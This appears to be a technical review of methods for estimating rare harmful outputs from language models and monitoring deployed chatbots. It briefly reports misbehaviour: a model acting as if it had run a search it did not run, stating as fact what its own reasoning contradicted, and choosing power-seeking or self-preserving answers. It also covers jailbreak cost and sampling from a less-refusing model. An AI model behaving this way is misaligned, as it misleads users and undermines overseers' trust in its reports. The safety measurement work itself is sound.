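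Adversarial tests can show that a failure is possible, which takes only one confirmed example. They can also measure how much effort a failure takes. An attack that succeeds once in 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding within 3,000, which offers little protection if attempts are cheap. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, therefore ranks four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak them reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. This cost can be estimated without data on real traffic because it doesn't depend on how many ordinary users the model has.

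Adversarial tests are also useful for comparing successive versions of a model. In the same post, Zvi quotes OpenAI saying it adjusted how its GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests after resistance to jailbreaks had fallen. If the attacks' success rate doubles from 2% to 4%, a developer needs about 1,140 independent attacks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Using the same attacks on both versions usually reduces that number, because differences in difficulty between the attacks no longer add to the error.

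## Can rare harmful outputs be estimated or forecast with fewer samples?

If a prompt has a query risk of 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about a million replies to see 100 harmful ones and estimate the risk with a relative standard error of 10%. Testing 300 such prompts would take about 300 million replies. Researchers have tried to reduce this number by making harmful replies more common in the sample and correcting for it, by extrapolating from a small set of prompts, and by searching directly for harmful replies.

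### Importance sampling

Importance sampling, the method behind the risk estimates for reworded prompts, weights each reply to correct for drawing it from an altered distribution. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the original model gives reply *x* to a prompt, and let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The query risk is

*Q* = sum over all replies of *p*(*x*) × *h*(*x*)

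Let *q*(*x*) be the probability of the same reply under the altered distribution. Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*x*) changes nothing:

*Q* = sum over all replies of *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

This is an average over replies from the altered distribution. A tester can therefore draw *k* replies from it, give each the weight *w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), and calculate

estimate = (1/*k*) × sum over the *k* replies of *w*(*x*) × *h*(*x*)

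The estimate is unbiased as long as the altered distribution can produce every harmful reply that the original can.

Suppose the query risk is 0.0001, and the altered distribution gives a harmful reply 20% of the time. If all the harmful replies have the same weight, that weight must be 0.0005, since 0.2 × 0.0005 = 0.0001. A sample of 500 replies will contain about 100 harmful ones, and the relative standard error of the risk estimate will be √(0.8/(500 × 0.2)), or about 9%. Direct sampling would need about 1.25 million replies for the same precision, 2,500 times as many.

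The best altered distribution would contain only the harmful replies, in their original proportions. Every weight would then equal *Q*, so a single reply would give *Q* exactly. But building this distribution requires already knowing which replies are harmful and how probable they are.

### How unequal weights destroy the gain

When the weights differ, the relative standard error is √((*A*/*Q*² − 1)/*k*), where *A* is the average of *w*² × *h* under the altered distribution. Because the weights are squared, a few replies with large weights can account for most of the error.

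Suppose half the risk in the example comes from replies that give harmful advice openly and half from replies that give it as a story. The altered distribution produces the open kind 19.9% of the time and the stories only 0.1% of the time. The weights are then 0.00005/0.199 = 0.00025 for open replies and 0.00005/0.001 = 0.05 for stories. The relative standard error with 500 replies rises from 9% to 71%. Direct sampling would need about 20,000 replies to match that, so the altered distribution now reduces the required sample by a factor of 40 instead of 2,500.

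Testers usually cannot detect this from the sample. It has a 61% chance of containing no stories. The estimate is then about 0.00005, half the true value, yet its calculated relative standard error is still 9%. One story would raise the estimate to about 0.00015. Testers can check for uneven weights by calculating an effective number of harmful replies, which is the squared sum of their weights divided by the sum of their squared weights. This number is only 2.2 in a sample with one story but about 100 in a sample with none, so the check does not reveal that the stories are missing.

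If the altered distribution never produces stories, the estimate settles at 0.00005 no matter how many replies the tester draws. Importance sampling can also need more replies than direct sampling. It needs 25 times as many if the original model writes a harmful story once in 20,000 replies and the altered distribution produces one only once in a million.

Uneven weights are hard to avoid in long replies. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the weight of a reply is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. In a reply of 300 tokens, a ratio of 0.98 at every token gives a weight of 0.0023, while a ratio of 0.97 gives 0.0001, about twenty times smaller.

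### Estimates from a less cautious version of the model

Angell and colleagues, who had found rare harmful replies by sampling each prompt 10,000 times, used importance sampling to estimate query risk from far fewer replies. They sample from a version of the same model adjusted to refuse less often. A stronger adjustment yields more harmful replies but makes the weights more uneven. To limit the unevenness, they can blend the adjusted model's predictions with the original's at each token, or switch back to the original after the start of the reply, so that the remaining tokens all have a ratio of 1. They chose the settings using a tenth of the 313 StrongREJECT prompts, then used the same adjusted version for all prompts.

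For five models, they compared estimates from 1,000 weighted replies per prompt with direct estimates from 10,000 ordinary replies, and the two agreed closely for most prompts. They estimate that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and report that 500 can be enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also tested two models on harmless but leading questions, 20 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 20 for hallucination (making up facts). Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

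The comparison with 10,000 direct replies is a weak test for rare harms. At a query risk of 1 in 10,000, only one of those replies is harmful on average, so the direct estimate has a relative standard error of 100%. Agreement with it shows only that the importance-sampling estimate is roughly the right size. The real saving at that risk level could be larger or smaller than reported.

The comparison also excludes every prompt whose direct replies included no harmful ones, which is 82% of prompts for Olmo-3-7B. This distorts the results for some of the remaining prompts. If a prompt with a query risk of 1 in 100,000 happens to produce a harmful reply, its direct estimate is at least 1 in 10,000. That is at least ten times too high, so a correct importance-sampling estimate will look at least ten times too low.

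Estimates far below 1 in 10,000 cannot be checked directly. For one prompt, the estimated query risk of Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, so a tester would need about 200 billion replies to expect one harmful reply. The true risk could be much higher if the adjusted model rarely produces the kind of harmful reply that Phi-4 is most likely to give. For the same prompt, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero, although one rewording had an estimated risk of 14%. High estimates are easier to verify. When Angell and colleagues sampled directly from the rewordings with the highest estimated risks, the results matched the estimates.

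The method requires access to the model's weights (the numbers set during training), so outside testers can use it only on models whose developers share them. The tests covered single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering. Angell and colleagues suggest extending the method to conversations by simulating the user and multiplying the ratios across turns. The combined ratios would probably be even more uneven, as they are for longer replies.

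### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. It needs a score *s* that measures how close an outcome is to the event, which occurs when the score reaches a threshold τ. With intermediate levels *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on up to τ,

P(*s* ≥ τ) = P(*s* ≥ *L*₁) × P(*s* ≥ *L*₂, given *s* ≥ *L*₁) × … × P(*s* ≥ τ, given that *s* has reached the level before)

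The algorithm might draw 1,000 outcomes and set the first level so that a tenth of them are above it. It discards the rest and copies the remaining 100 until there are 1,000 again. It then changes each copy in small random steps, rejecting any step that would take the copy below the level, and sets the next level in the same way.

Estimating a probability of 1 in a million takes six such levels. If the 1,000 outcomes at each level were independent, the estimate would have a relative standard error of about 23%. Direct sampling would need 18.5 million draws to match that. In practice, the error is larger because the copies resemble each other, and the random steps require extra computation.

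In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied splitting to low-probability estimation, which aims to estimate how often a random input makes a model output a particular token. The model always outputs its most probable token, so the randomness is in the input, whereas query risk concerns random replies to a fixed input.

They used a benchmark by Wu and Hilton with eight kinds of artificial input and three tiny models of one, two and four layers (modern language models have dozens). The target tokens had probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. To get reference values, Wu and Hilton ran the models on 4.3 billion random inputs. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion would appear only about four times in that many inputs, so its reference value has a relative standard error of almost 50%.

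Two existing methods apply importance sampling to the input text. They often find no input that produces the rarest tokens and then return an estimate of zero. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, uses the model's *activations*, the internal numbers from which it calculates its output. It splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 1,000 activations yield a million combinations. This treats the two parts as independent when they may not be, and the method tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities.

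Parulekar and Liu also work with activations, but use splitting. Their score is the target token's lead over the highest-ranked other token, and it is negative until the target ranks first. The algorithm samples activations from a distribution fitted to real ones, so any error in the fit carries over to the estimate. It may also sample activations that no real text would produce.

### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

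Which of these methods is best depends on how an evaluation penalises errors. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability *q* and an estimate *p* is

*q*/*p* − ln(*q*/*p*) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Squared error on a logarithmic scale treats overestimates and underestimates equally, but is also infinite at zero. Parulekar and Liu therefore propose a family of losses:

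*q*^(α − 2) × integral from *q* to *p* of (*t* − *q*) / (*t* + ε)^α d*t*

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero. The factor in front makes a tenfold error count about equally at every level of rarity. The loss is nearly symmetric when α is 1.5, and larger values of α penalise underestimates more. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the loss is the Itakura–Saito loss.

Splitting had lower squared logarithmic error than quadratic logit decomposition for all three models. With α = 1.5, splitting had the lowest loss for two models and about the same loss as quadratic logit decomposition for the third. With α = 2, quadratic logit decomposition had lower loss than splitting because it tends to overestimate, which avoided the heaviest penalties.

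A safety team may reasonably prefer a method that errs on the high side. But the reversal doesn't mean that quadratic logit decomposition is better at identifying which tokens are rare. Multiplying all the splitting estimates by a suitable constant would also reduce the penalty for underestimates, although choosing that constant requires tests with known answers. The results also cover only single tokens in very small models, so they are weak evidence of how well either method would estimate the probability of a harmful reply.

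### Biased sampling of whole replies

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow a method from statistical physics to study complete replies. They choose a score φ(*x*) for each reply and sample from the distribution

*p*_λ(*x*) = *p*(*x*) × e^(−λφ(*x*)) / *Z*(λ)

where *Z*(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A negative λ favours replies with high scores, and a larger value in either direction pushes further into the tails. To sample from this distribution, they repeatedly cut the current text at a random point and let the model write a new ending, then accept or reject it by a rule that depends on the score. Finally, they combine samples from several values of λ and reweight them to recover the original distribution.

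When they do this, the original probabilities *p*(*x*) cancel out of the weights. Dorman and colleagues therefore say the basic method needs only the model's replies, although the tester must be able to make the model continue its own partial text.

Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, and looked for text that was unusually hard to read. For one prompt, they compared 4.2 million directly sampled completions with biased samples using about the same number of tokens. The biased samples gave estimates for outcomes orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling could reach. But doubling the length of the sampling runs changed some tail estimates by nearly 100%. They conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

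Many of the texts that were hardest to read repeated one syllable dozens of times. The model assigned some of these repetitive texts a fairly high probability, even though its training data contained nothing like them. A developer could flag such text before the reply is complete by checking for repeated tokens, which takes little computation.

The method would be harder to apply to harmful replies. Reading difficulty varies gradually, so the algorithm can move towards harder texts in small steps. If a judge scores almost every reply as 0 and a rare harmful one as 1, there is no way to tell from the scores which harmless replies are closer to being harmful. Multilevel splitting has the same problem. Dorman and colleagues recommend finding a more gradual measure that correlates with the rare property, but that measure would need its own validation.

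### Forecasting the most dangerous queries

The methods for estimating query risk reduce the number of replies needed for each prompt, but they don't cover prompts outside the test. If a test has 300 prompts and users send millions, the most dangerous user prompts will probably be riskier than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts how much riskier they will be, using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

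Let *R*(*n*) be the query risk that one query in *n* exceeds. A test with 1,000 queries gives an estimate of *R*(100) and a rough one of *R*(1,000), but *R*(100,000) requires extrapolation. Jones and colleagues first convert each query risk *Q* to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *Q*)

They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line:

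ln(share of queries above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

Here *a* is negative. Setting the share to 1/*n* and solving for the score gives

ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

(The paper's final formula has the wrong sign for *b*.) They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and convert the forecast back to a query risk with *R*(*n*) = e^(−e^(−ψ(*n*))). Each tenfold increase in *n* therefore multiplies −ln *R*(*n*) by the same factor. In the following example, that factor is two-thirds. The first two rows are measured, and the last two are forecasts.

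| *n* | *R*(*n*) | −ln *R*(*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 13.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 6.1 |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 4.1 |

Small errors in the measured values change the forecast substantially. Halving the measured *R*(1,000) would lower the forecast for 100,000 queries to 0.6%, and doubling it would raise the forecast to 3.9%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, because they could calculate this without sampling any replies. They forecast results for up to 500,000 queries from tests with 100 to 1,000. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The table gives the average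 errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen risk | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, yet 72% of the forecasts of the highest query risk were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. The method did better in some settings. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

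Only 34% of the forecasts were below the actual value, compared with 72% of those from the normal distribution. Even a perfect value of *R*(*n*) would be below the highest of *n* query risks 63% of the time, so the extrapolation itself seems to overestimate the risk. Overestimating is safer than underestimating for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

The probability of one exact sentence is a poor substitute for the probability of harm, since a model can give the same information in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test with actual replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting a reply as harmful if it contained a key word for the substance. They sampled 100 or 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries. Their forecasts of the highest query risk were off by 17 percentage points on average, and were right about whether it would exceed 50% in three-quarters of cases.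 With 100 replies per query, a query with a risk of 0.1% has a 90% chance of producing no harmful reply, so this approach can measure only fairly high risks. Importance sampling could estimate low risks better.

Another test used 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that developers give a model for a particular application. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest probability that a model would choose a power-seeking, self-preserving or similar answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for forecasts based on the normal distribution. Forecasts would be most useful when no system prompt in the smaller test had pushed the probability above 50%, but in those cases the errors were 14 and 18 points, respectively. The researchers note that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from its behaviour in open-ended tasks.

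All these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as those in the test. This assumption fails when attackers adapt their queries to the model's replies or when users find new applications. The forecasts also lack confidence intervals.

Angell and colleagues also predicted the highest risk among unseen queries, using 7,725 reworded prompts with query risks from importance sampling. If *F*(τ) is the share of test queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds τ is

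1 − *F*(τ)^*n*

The predictions were accurate, but the task was easier. They used 30% of the queries to predict the other 70%, so the second set was only about 2.3 times as large as the first. They also divided the rewordings at random, so almost every request in the second set had other wordings in the first. The result is therefore weak evidence about requests on new topics.

### Limits that hold with certainty

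Estimates and forecasts can be wrong by an unknown amount. A Clopper-Pearson interval controls the chance of error, but its lower limit is usually zero for a very rare harm. For a single prompt, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate a lower limit that doesn't depend on chance in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*.

One method treats all possible replies to a query as a tree that branches at every token. The probability of a reply is the product of the token probabilities along its path. An algorithm explores the tree, using the model's activations to favour branches that seem likely to become harmful, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful replies it finds. This total is a lower bound on the query risk, which is the probability that the model gives a harmful reply to the query. If the algorithm finds two harmful replies with probabilities of 3 in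 10 million and 1 in 10 million, the query risk must be at least 4 in 10 million. When a partial reply is already harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too, so the algorithm adds the partial reply's whole probability to the total. The bound is lower if the activations guide the search poorly, but it remains valid, and further searching can only raise it.

For one dangerous request to Llama 3.2 3B at a temperature of 1.0, the search found a lower limit of about 1 in 2.4 million on the probability of a harmful reply after generating only 1,000 tokens. Direct sampling with the same number of tokens produced no harmful replies, and its Clopper-Pearson interval ran from 0% to 5.2%. At a temperature of 0.2, which makes replies less random, the search's lower limit was below 1 in a quintillion. For a similar request to Phi-4, the highest lower limit was about 3 in 100 trillion.

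These lower limits can prove that a model is unsafe by a given standard. For example, Llama 3.2 3B would fail if the highest acceptable query risk for that request were 1 in 10 million. The limits can't prove that a model is safe, because the true risk may be far above them. For an upper limit, Nazeri and colleagues still use Clopper-Pearson.

In principle, the tree could also give a guaranteed upper limit on the query risk, equal to 1 minus the total probability of the complete replies known to be harmless. To show that the risk is below 1 in a million, the search would have to find harmless replies whose probabilities add up to more than 99.9999%. This may be possible when a model nearly always refuses in the same few words, but not when it can answer in countless ways.

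The certainty also depends on how replies are judged. Several of the tests counted a reply as harmful if it contained any word from a short list, so a refusal that mentioned one of those words would have counted too.

### Access and subgroups

| Source | Result | Access needed | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Estimate of query risk | Weights | Harmful replies from five open models |
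| Parulekar and Liu | Estimate of how often random inputs produce a token | Activations | Models with one to four layers |
| Dorman and colleagues | Estimate of how often replies have extreme scores | Replies only, in the basic version | Reading difficulty in a small story model |
| Jones and colleagues | Forecast of the highest query risks | Output probabilities in most tests, replies in one | Claude 3 and 3.5 models |
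| Nazeri and colleagues | Certain lower limit for one prompt | Output probabilities and activations | A few requests to small open models |

None of the five papers' main results compare accuracy between languages, groups of users or types of request. Jones and colleagues covered 19 substances but combined the errors across them. Parulekar and Liu come closest to such a comparison, with eight kinds of artificial input. Some of their worst underestimates were for one of these kinds, where the fitted formula matched the extreme activations poorly.

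The accuracy of the other methods could easily vary between subgroups too. With importance sampling, a model adjusted mainly on English prompts may still refuse in Swahili, which would make the estimates for Swahili too low. If 16 of the 313 prompts were in Swahili, a random tenth used to choose the settings would include none of them about one time in five.

A subgroup that makes up 2% of 1,000 test queries has only 20 queries, so its ten highest scores come from half of them. A forecast that fits a line through those scores describes the subgroup's ordinary queries instead of its most dangerous ones. Forecasting the subgroup's risk separately would take hundreds of queries from that subgroup, and checking the forecast would take thousands more.

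## How can rare harms be measured in the use of a deployed AI system?

A popular chatbot has more conversations in a day than most safety tests have prompts. These conversations also contain the real mix of user requests, so evaluators can estimate the harm rate in use directly from a random sample.

### What real use adds and what it lacks

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI show how far test results can diverge from real use. They had an AI judge score ChatGPT replies from successive models, and compared the results with those from a test set of difficult prompts, taken from real use because earlier models had failed on them. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both had a failure rate of 0.0% on the extremism prompts, but the rate of extremist replies in use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000. On prompts about non-violent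 crime, the failure rate fell from 7.7% to zero, while the rate in use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000.

Real use also reveals failures that nobody thought to test for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues had an automated system look for other new kinds of failure in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, and it found none. A failure with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear 20 times on average in that many conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The result rules out new failures more common than this only if the system never misses one that appears ten times or more, which is a strong assumption.

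Real use of an AI system lacks a record of the right answer. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, lists this among the main barriers to monitoring. Correct labels are often late, expensive or unavailable. The developer also doesn't usually learn what a user did after the conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of actual harm in conversations with Anthropic's Claude, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They could count only users who said so in the same conversation, so they treat their figures as lower limits.

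User complaints are a poor way to measure rare harms. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations in which Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

### Published rates and their denominators

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
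|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (users), suicidal ideation or intent (messages) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that ChatGPT has about 800 million weekly users. With that many users, the first row corresponds to 560,000 people a week and each of the other rows to 1.2 million.

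These figures count signs of distress in users, not harmful replies from the model. OpenAI also says that replies falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common after an update, but it doesn't say how common they were before. It warns that small differences in measurement can change the figures substantially, and that detecting a useful share of these conversations means accepting some false alarms. It doesn't publish confidence intervals, the share of flags that are correct, or the share of cases it detects.

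The rate of signs of psychosis or mania is seven times as high per user as per message. To see how, suppose a million people use a chatbot in a week and send 50 million messages in 5 million conversations. If 700 of them send 5,000 messages with such signs, in 1,500 conversations, the rate is 0.01% of messages, 0.03% of conversations and 0.07% of users.

The rate per user also depends on the length of the period. If the same million people use the chatbot all year and 700 of them show signs each week, the yearly rate is 0.07% if they are the same 700 every week and about 3.6% if they are different people each time. The rate per message can change even if nobody's distress does, because it halves if people send twice as many messages after they start using the chatbot for spreadsheets. A rate per reply is best for comparing models, while a rate per user shows how many people a problem affects.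 OpenAI's two suicide figures can't be compared in this way, because the user figure counts only explicit signs and the message figure includes implicit ones.

Sharma and colleagues report rates per conversation for 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem was a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140. The Wilson interval for that rate is roughly 0.072% to 0.081%.

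That interval greatly understates the total uncertainty. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a second rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. The screening missed just over 10% of conversations with a moderate or severe problem. Over 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a model could achieve that while rating many moderate cases as severe. If 0.5% of conversations had a moderate problem and the model rated a tenth of them as severe, those mistakes alone would add 0.05 percentage points to the estimated rate of severe problems. Sharma and colleagues say their results shouldn't be taken as high-precision estimates.

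The overall rate also depends on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe problem, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use.

Williams and colleagues report that, in March 2026, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies, encouraged emotional dependence in 32.1, and stated something as fact when its own reasoning indicated otherwise in 322.3. At the first rate, 700,000 replies would include about 26 with unsafe help with self-harm, which gives a relative standard error of 20%. The data exclude business customers, conversations with attached files and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models, so rates across all of ChatGPT may differ.

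The rate of 32.1 per 100,000 (0.032%) counts replies that encourage emotional attachment, which could be to any user. OpenAI's earlier figure of 0.03% counts messages in which users seem emotionally attached. The two rates are almost the same, but that doesn't mean the model mishandles nearly every message that shows attachment.

Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who called recording the uncertainty of monitoring results "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

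### What breaks a series

A change in the published rate may come from the model, the software around it, the judge or the users. For example, if the judge's false-positive rate rises from 0.01% to 0.02%, the observed rate rises by about 10 per 100,000, which is more than the entire self-harm rate for GPT-5.4.

Changes to filters and system prompts are harder for outsiders to see. In 2025, OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations to safer models. This could reduce harm overall but make the safer models look worse, because they now handle more of the difficult conversations. Comparing each model's harm rate before and after the change would therefore be misleading, but comparing the rate for the whole service would not.

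Rates can vary a lot even without a new model. For the median type of failure, Williams and colleagues found more variation between weeks under one model than between successive models, although the largest changes came with new models. Some of the weekly variation may come from system-prompt updates. The researchers had sampled conversations from long periods to cover seasonal variation, but concluded that the most recent data might have predicted the next model's rates better.

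A change in who uses a system can still affect the measured rate of harm after an analyst has held everything else constant. Sharma and colleagues applied one set of classifiers to over 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe problems rose, particularly from about June 2025. A change of classifier can't have caused the rise, since the same set was used throughout, and a shift towards riskier topics can't explain all of it, since rates also rose within those topics.

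The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and a new model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump. People may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the model made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may have rated conversations to complain about them, leaving a larger share of personal conversations in the data. Sharma and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart.

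Rao and colleagues report that practitioners want baselines, thresholds for action and better ways to detect drift, but they do not prescribe a method. The list of open questions that NIST (2026) released with their publication includes how often to monitor. A sensible schedule would include regular checks and an extra one after every known change, with a sequential method to limit false alarms.

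### Combining data across a break

When the judge changes, the developer can rescore old transcripts with the new one and then combine the periods. Williams and colleagues rescored GPT-5's results on the difficult prompts because the judges had changed since OpenAI first published those results. The rescoring needs to include conversations that the old judge didn't flag, since the new judge may detect harms that the old one missed.

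Rescoring doesn't help when the model changes, because the old transcripts contain the old model's replies. The developer can instead run the new model on the same inputs. Williams and colleagues take a real conversation up to one of the user's messages, discard the rest and have the new model write the next reply. A judge then scores these replies in the same way as real ones.

Williams and colleagues tested how well the simulation predicts rates in use. Among 13 cases in which the rate of a type of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12, while the difficult prompts did so in 7. The simulation was less good at estimating the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, its estimates were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2. The worst error was for the calculator problem,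 which had a predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000 and an actual rate of 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, such as how its tools worked.

Running both models in the simulation can cancel some of this error:

estimated new rate = old rate in use × (new model's simulated rate / old model's simulated rate)

The rate of harassment in use was 56.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2, and the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Multiplying 56.0 by the ratio of the simulated rates (36.5/37.6) gives an estimate of 54 for GPT-5.4, which is much closer to the actual rate of 63.4 than the simulated 36.5 is. This adjustment doesn't always help: for non-violent crime it gives 8.0, when the actual rate was 11.4 and the simulated rate was 12.0. The adjusted estimate also contains chance error from three counts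 instead of one.

An analyst can add counts from the old and new models without adjustment only if the two models' rates are nearly equal, and showing that takes hundreds of events. With fewer events, it is safer to report the periods separately. If only the mix of topics has changed, the analyst can keep both periods and weight each topic's rate by its current share of use.

Outside researchers can run similar simulations on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 of them, and their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. OpenAI notes that chats from people who agree to share them may not be representative of more sensitive uses. Public data are also too sparse for small groups. A language used in 2% of the 100,000 conversations would have only 2,000, and at a harm rate of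 1 in 10,000, these would probably include no harmful replies.

### A plan for one language

Suppose a chatbot has 4 million conversations a month, and 2% of them (80,000) are in a particular language. The developer expects about 1 in 10,000 of these to contain at least one harmful reply, or about eight a month.

A random sample of a million conversations a month would contain only two harmful ones in this language, so the judge scores every conversation in the language and a random 2% of all others for comparison.

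The developer pools three months of data, which is close to the best window if the rate could drift by 10% a month. This gives 240,000 conversations, of which about 24 are expected to be harmful, and a relative margin of error of 40%. The developer sets the dates in advance and changes neither the model nor the judge between them. If an update becomes unavoidable after two months, the developer treats those months as a separate period, with about 16 expected harmful conversations.

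Suppose the judge flags 90% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones. Reviewers who speak the language check about 2,420 flagged conversations and confirm harm in 22. They also check 5,000 random unflagged conversations and find no harm. A second reviewer checks every apparent harm, because even experts disagree. Clinicians who rated model replies for OpenAI agreed on only 71% to 77% of them.

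The confirmed rate is 22 in 240,000, or 0.92 per 10,000, with an exact Poisson interval from 0.57 to 1.39. But the 22 conversations came from 18 users, two of whom had three each, so they give only about as much information as 14 independent events. Allowing for this widens the interval to between 0.5 and 1.5.

The reviewers have not seen the harmful conversations that the judge missed. To estimate how many there are, the developer runs the judge on 100 known harmful conversations in the language, and it detects 90. Dividing the measured rate by 0.9 gives a corrected rate of 1.0 per 10,000, with an interval from about 0.6 to 1.7. This assumes that real harms are as easy to detect as the known examples.

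The 5,000 unflagged conversations provide a weak check that doesn't rely on that assumption. With no harm among them, the upper limit for missed harms is 7.4 per 10,000. Adding the upper limit of 1.5 for confirmed harms gives about 9 per 10,000. Lowering the limit for missed harms to 1 per 10,000 would take about 37,000 reviews with no harm found.

If the judge detects real harms as well as it detected the known examples, the developer can say that about 1 in 10,000 conversations in this language contained a harmful reply during those three months, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 1.7 per 10,000. Without that assumption, the rate could be as high as 9 in 10,000. The data don't show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, or that it will stay the same after the next update.

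The plan is also barely large enough to compare languages. Distinguishing a rate of 2 in 10,000 from 1 in 10,000 with 80% power requires about 235,000 independent conversations in each group. If harms cluster among users as they did here, each group needs about 360,000 conversations, or four and a half months of data.

### Privacy and subgroup membership

A user's language is easy to record because it is visible in the text. Age, ethnicity and disability usually aren't visible unless the user mentions them, and people who mention them may use the chatbot differently from those who don't. Participants in the NIST workshops wanted to know whether a system's users were, for example, children or doctors, because this changes the stakes. Rao and colleagues describe how difficult it is to learn this without collecting identifying information.

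A developer could have a model guess who belongs to a group, but mistakes are a serious problem when the group is small. If the group makes up 2% of users and the model correctly classifies 99% of members and 99% of non-members, a third of the people it labels as members are not. If the true harm rate were 3 per 10,000 in the group and 1 per 10,000 elsewhere, the measured rate for the group would be 2.3 per 10,000.

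Privacy protections can also make the statistics less reliable. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell whether several came from the same person. If every affected user had three such conversations, the study's confidence intervals should be about 1.7 times as wide. The developer could correct for this without recording names by giving each user a random code and deleting the codes after the analysis.

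Publishing small counts can reveal who people are, even without names. A report of one harmful conversation about a rare illness, in a minority language and a particular week, might let an acquaintance recognise the user. Grouping the counts over longer periods and broader topics reduces this risk but can hide a change in the rate.

Deleting old conversations protects users but prevents the developer from rescoring them. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations only for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to use rated ones for their historical comparison. A developer that deletes transcripts can still compare two judges by running both on new conversations for a while before retiring the old judge. For the language in the plan, three months of overlap would provide about 24 harmful conversations for comparing the judges.
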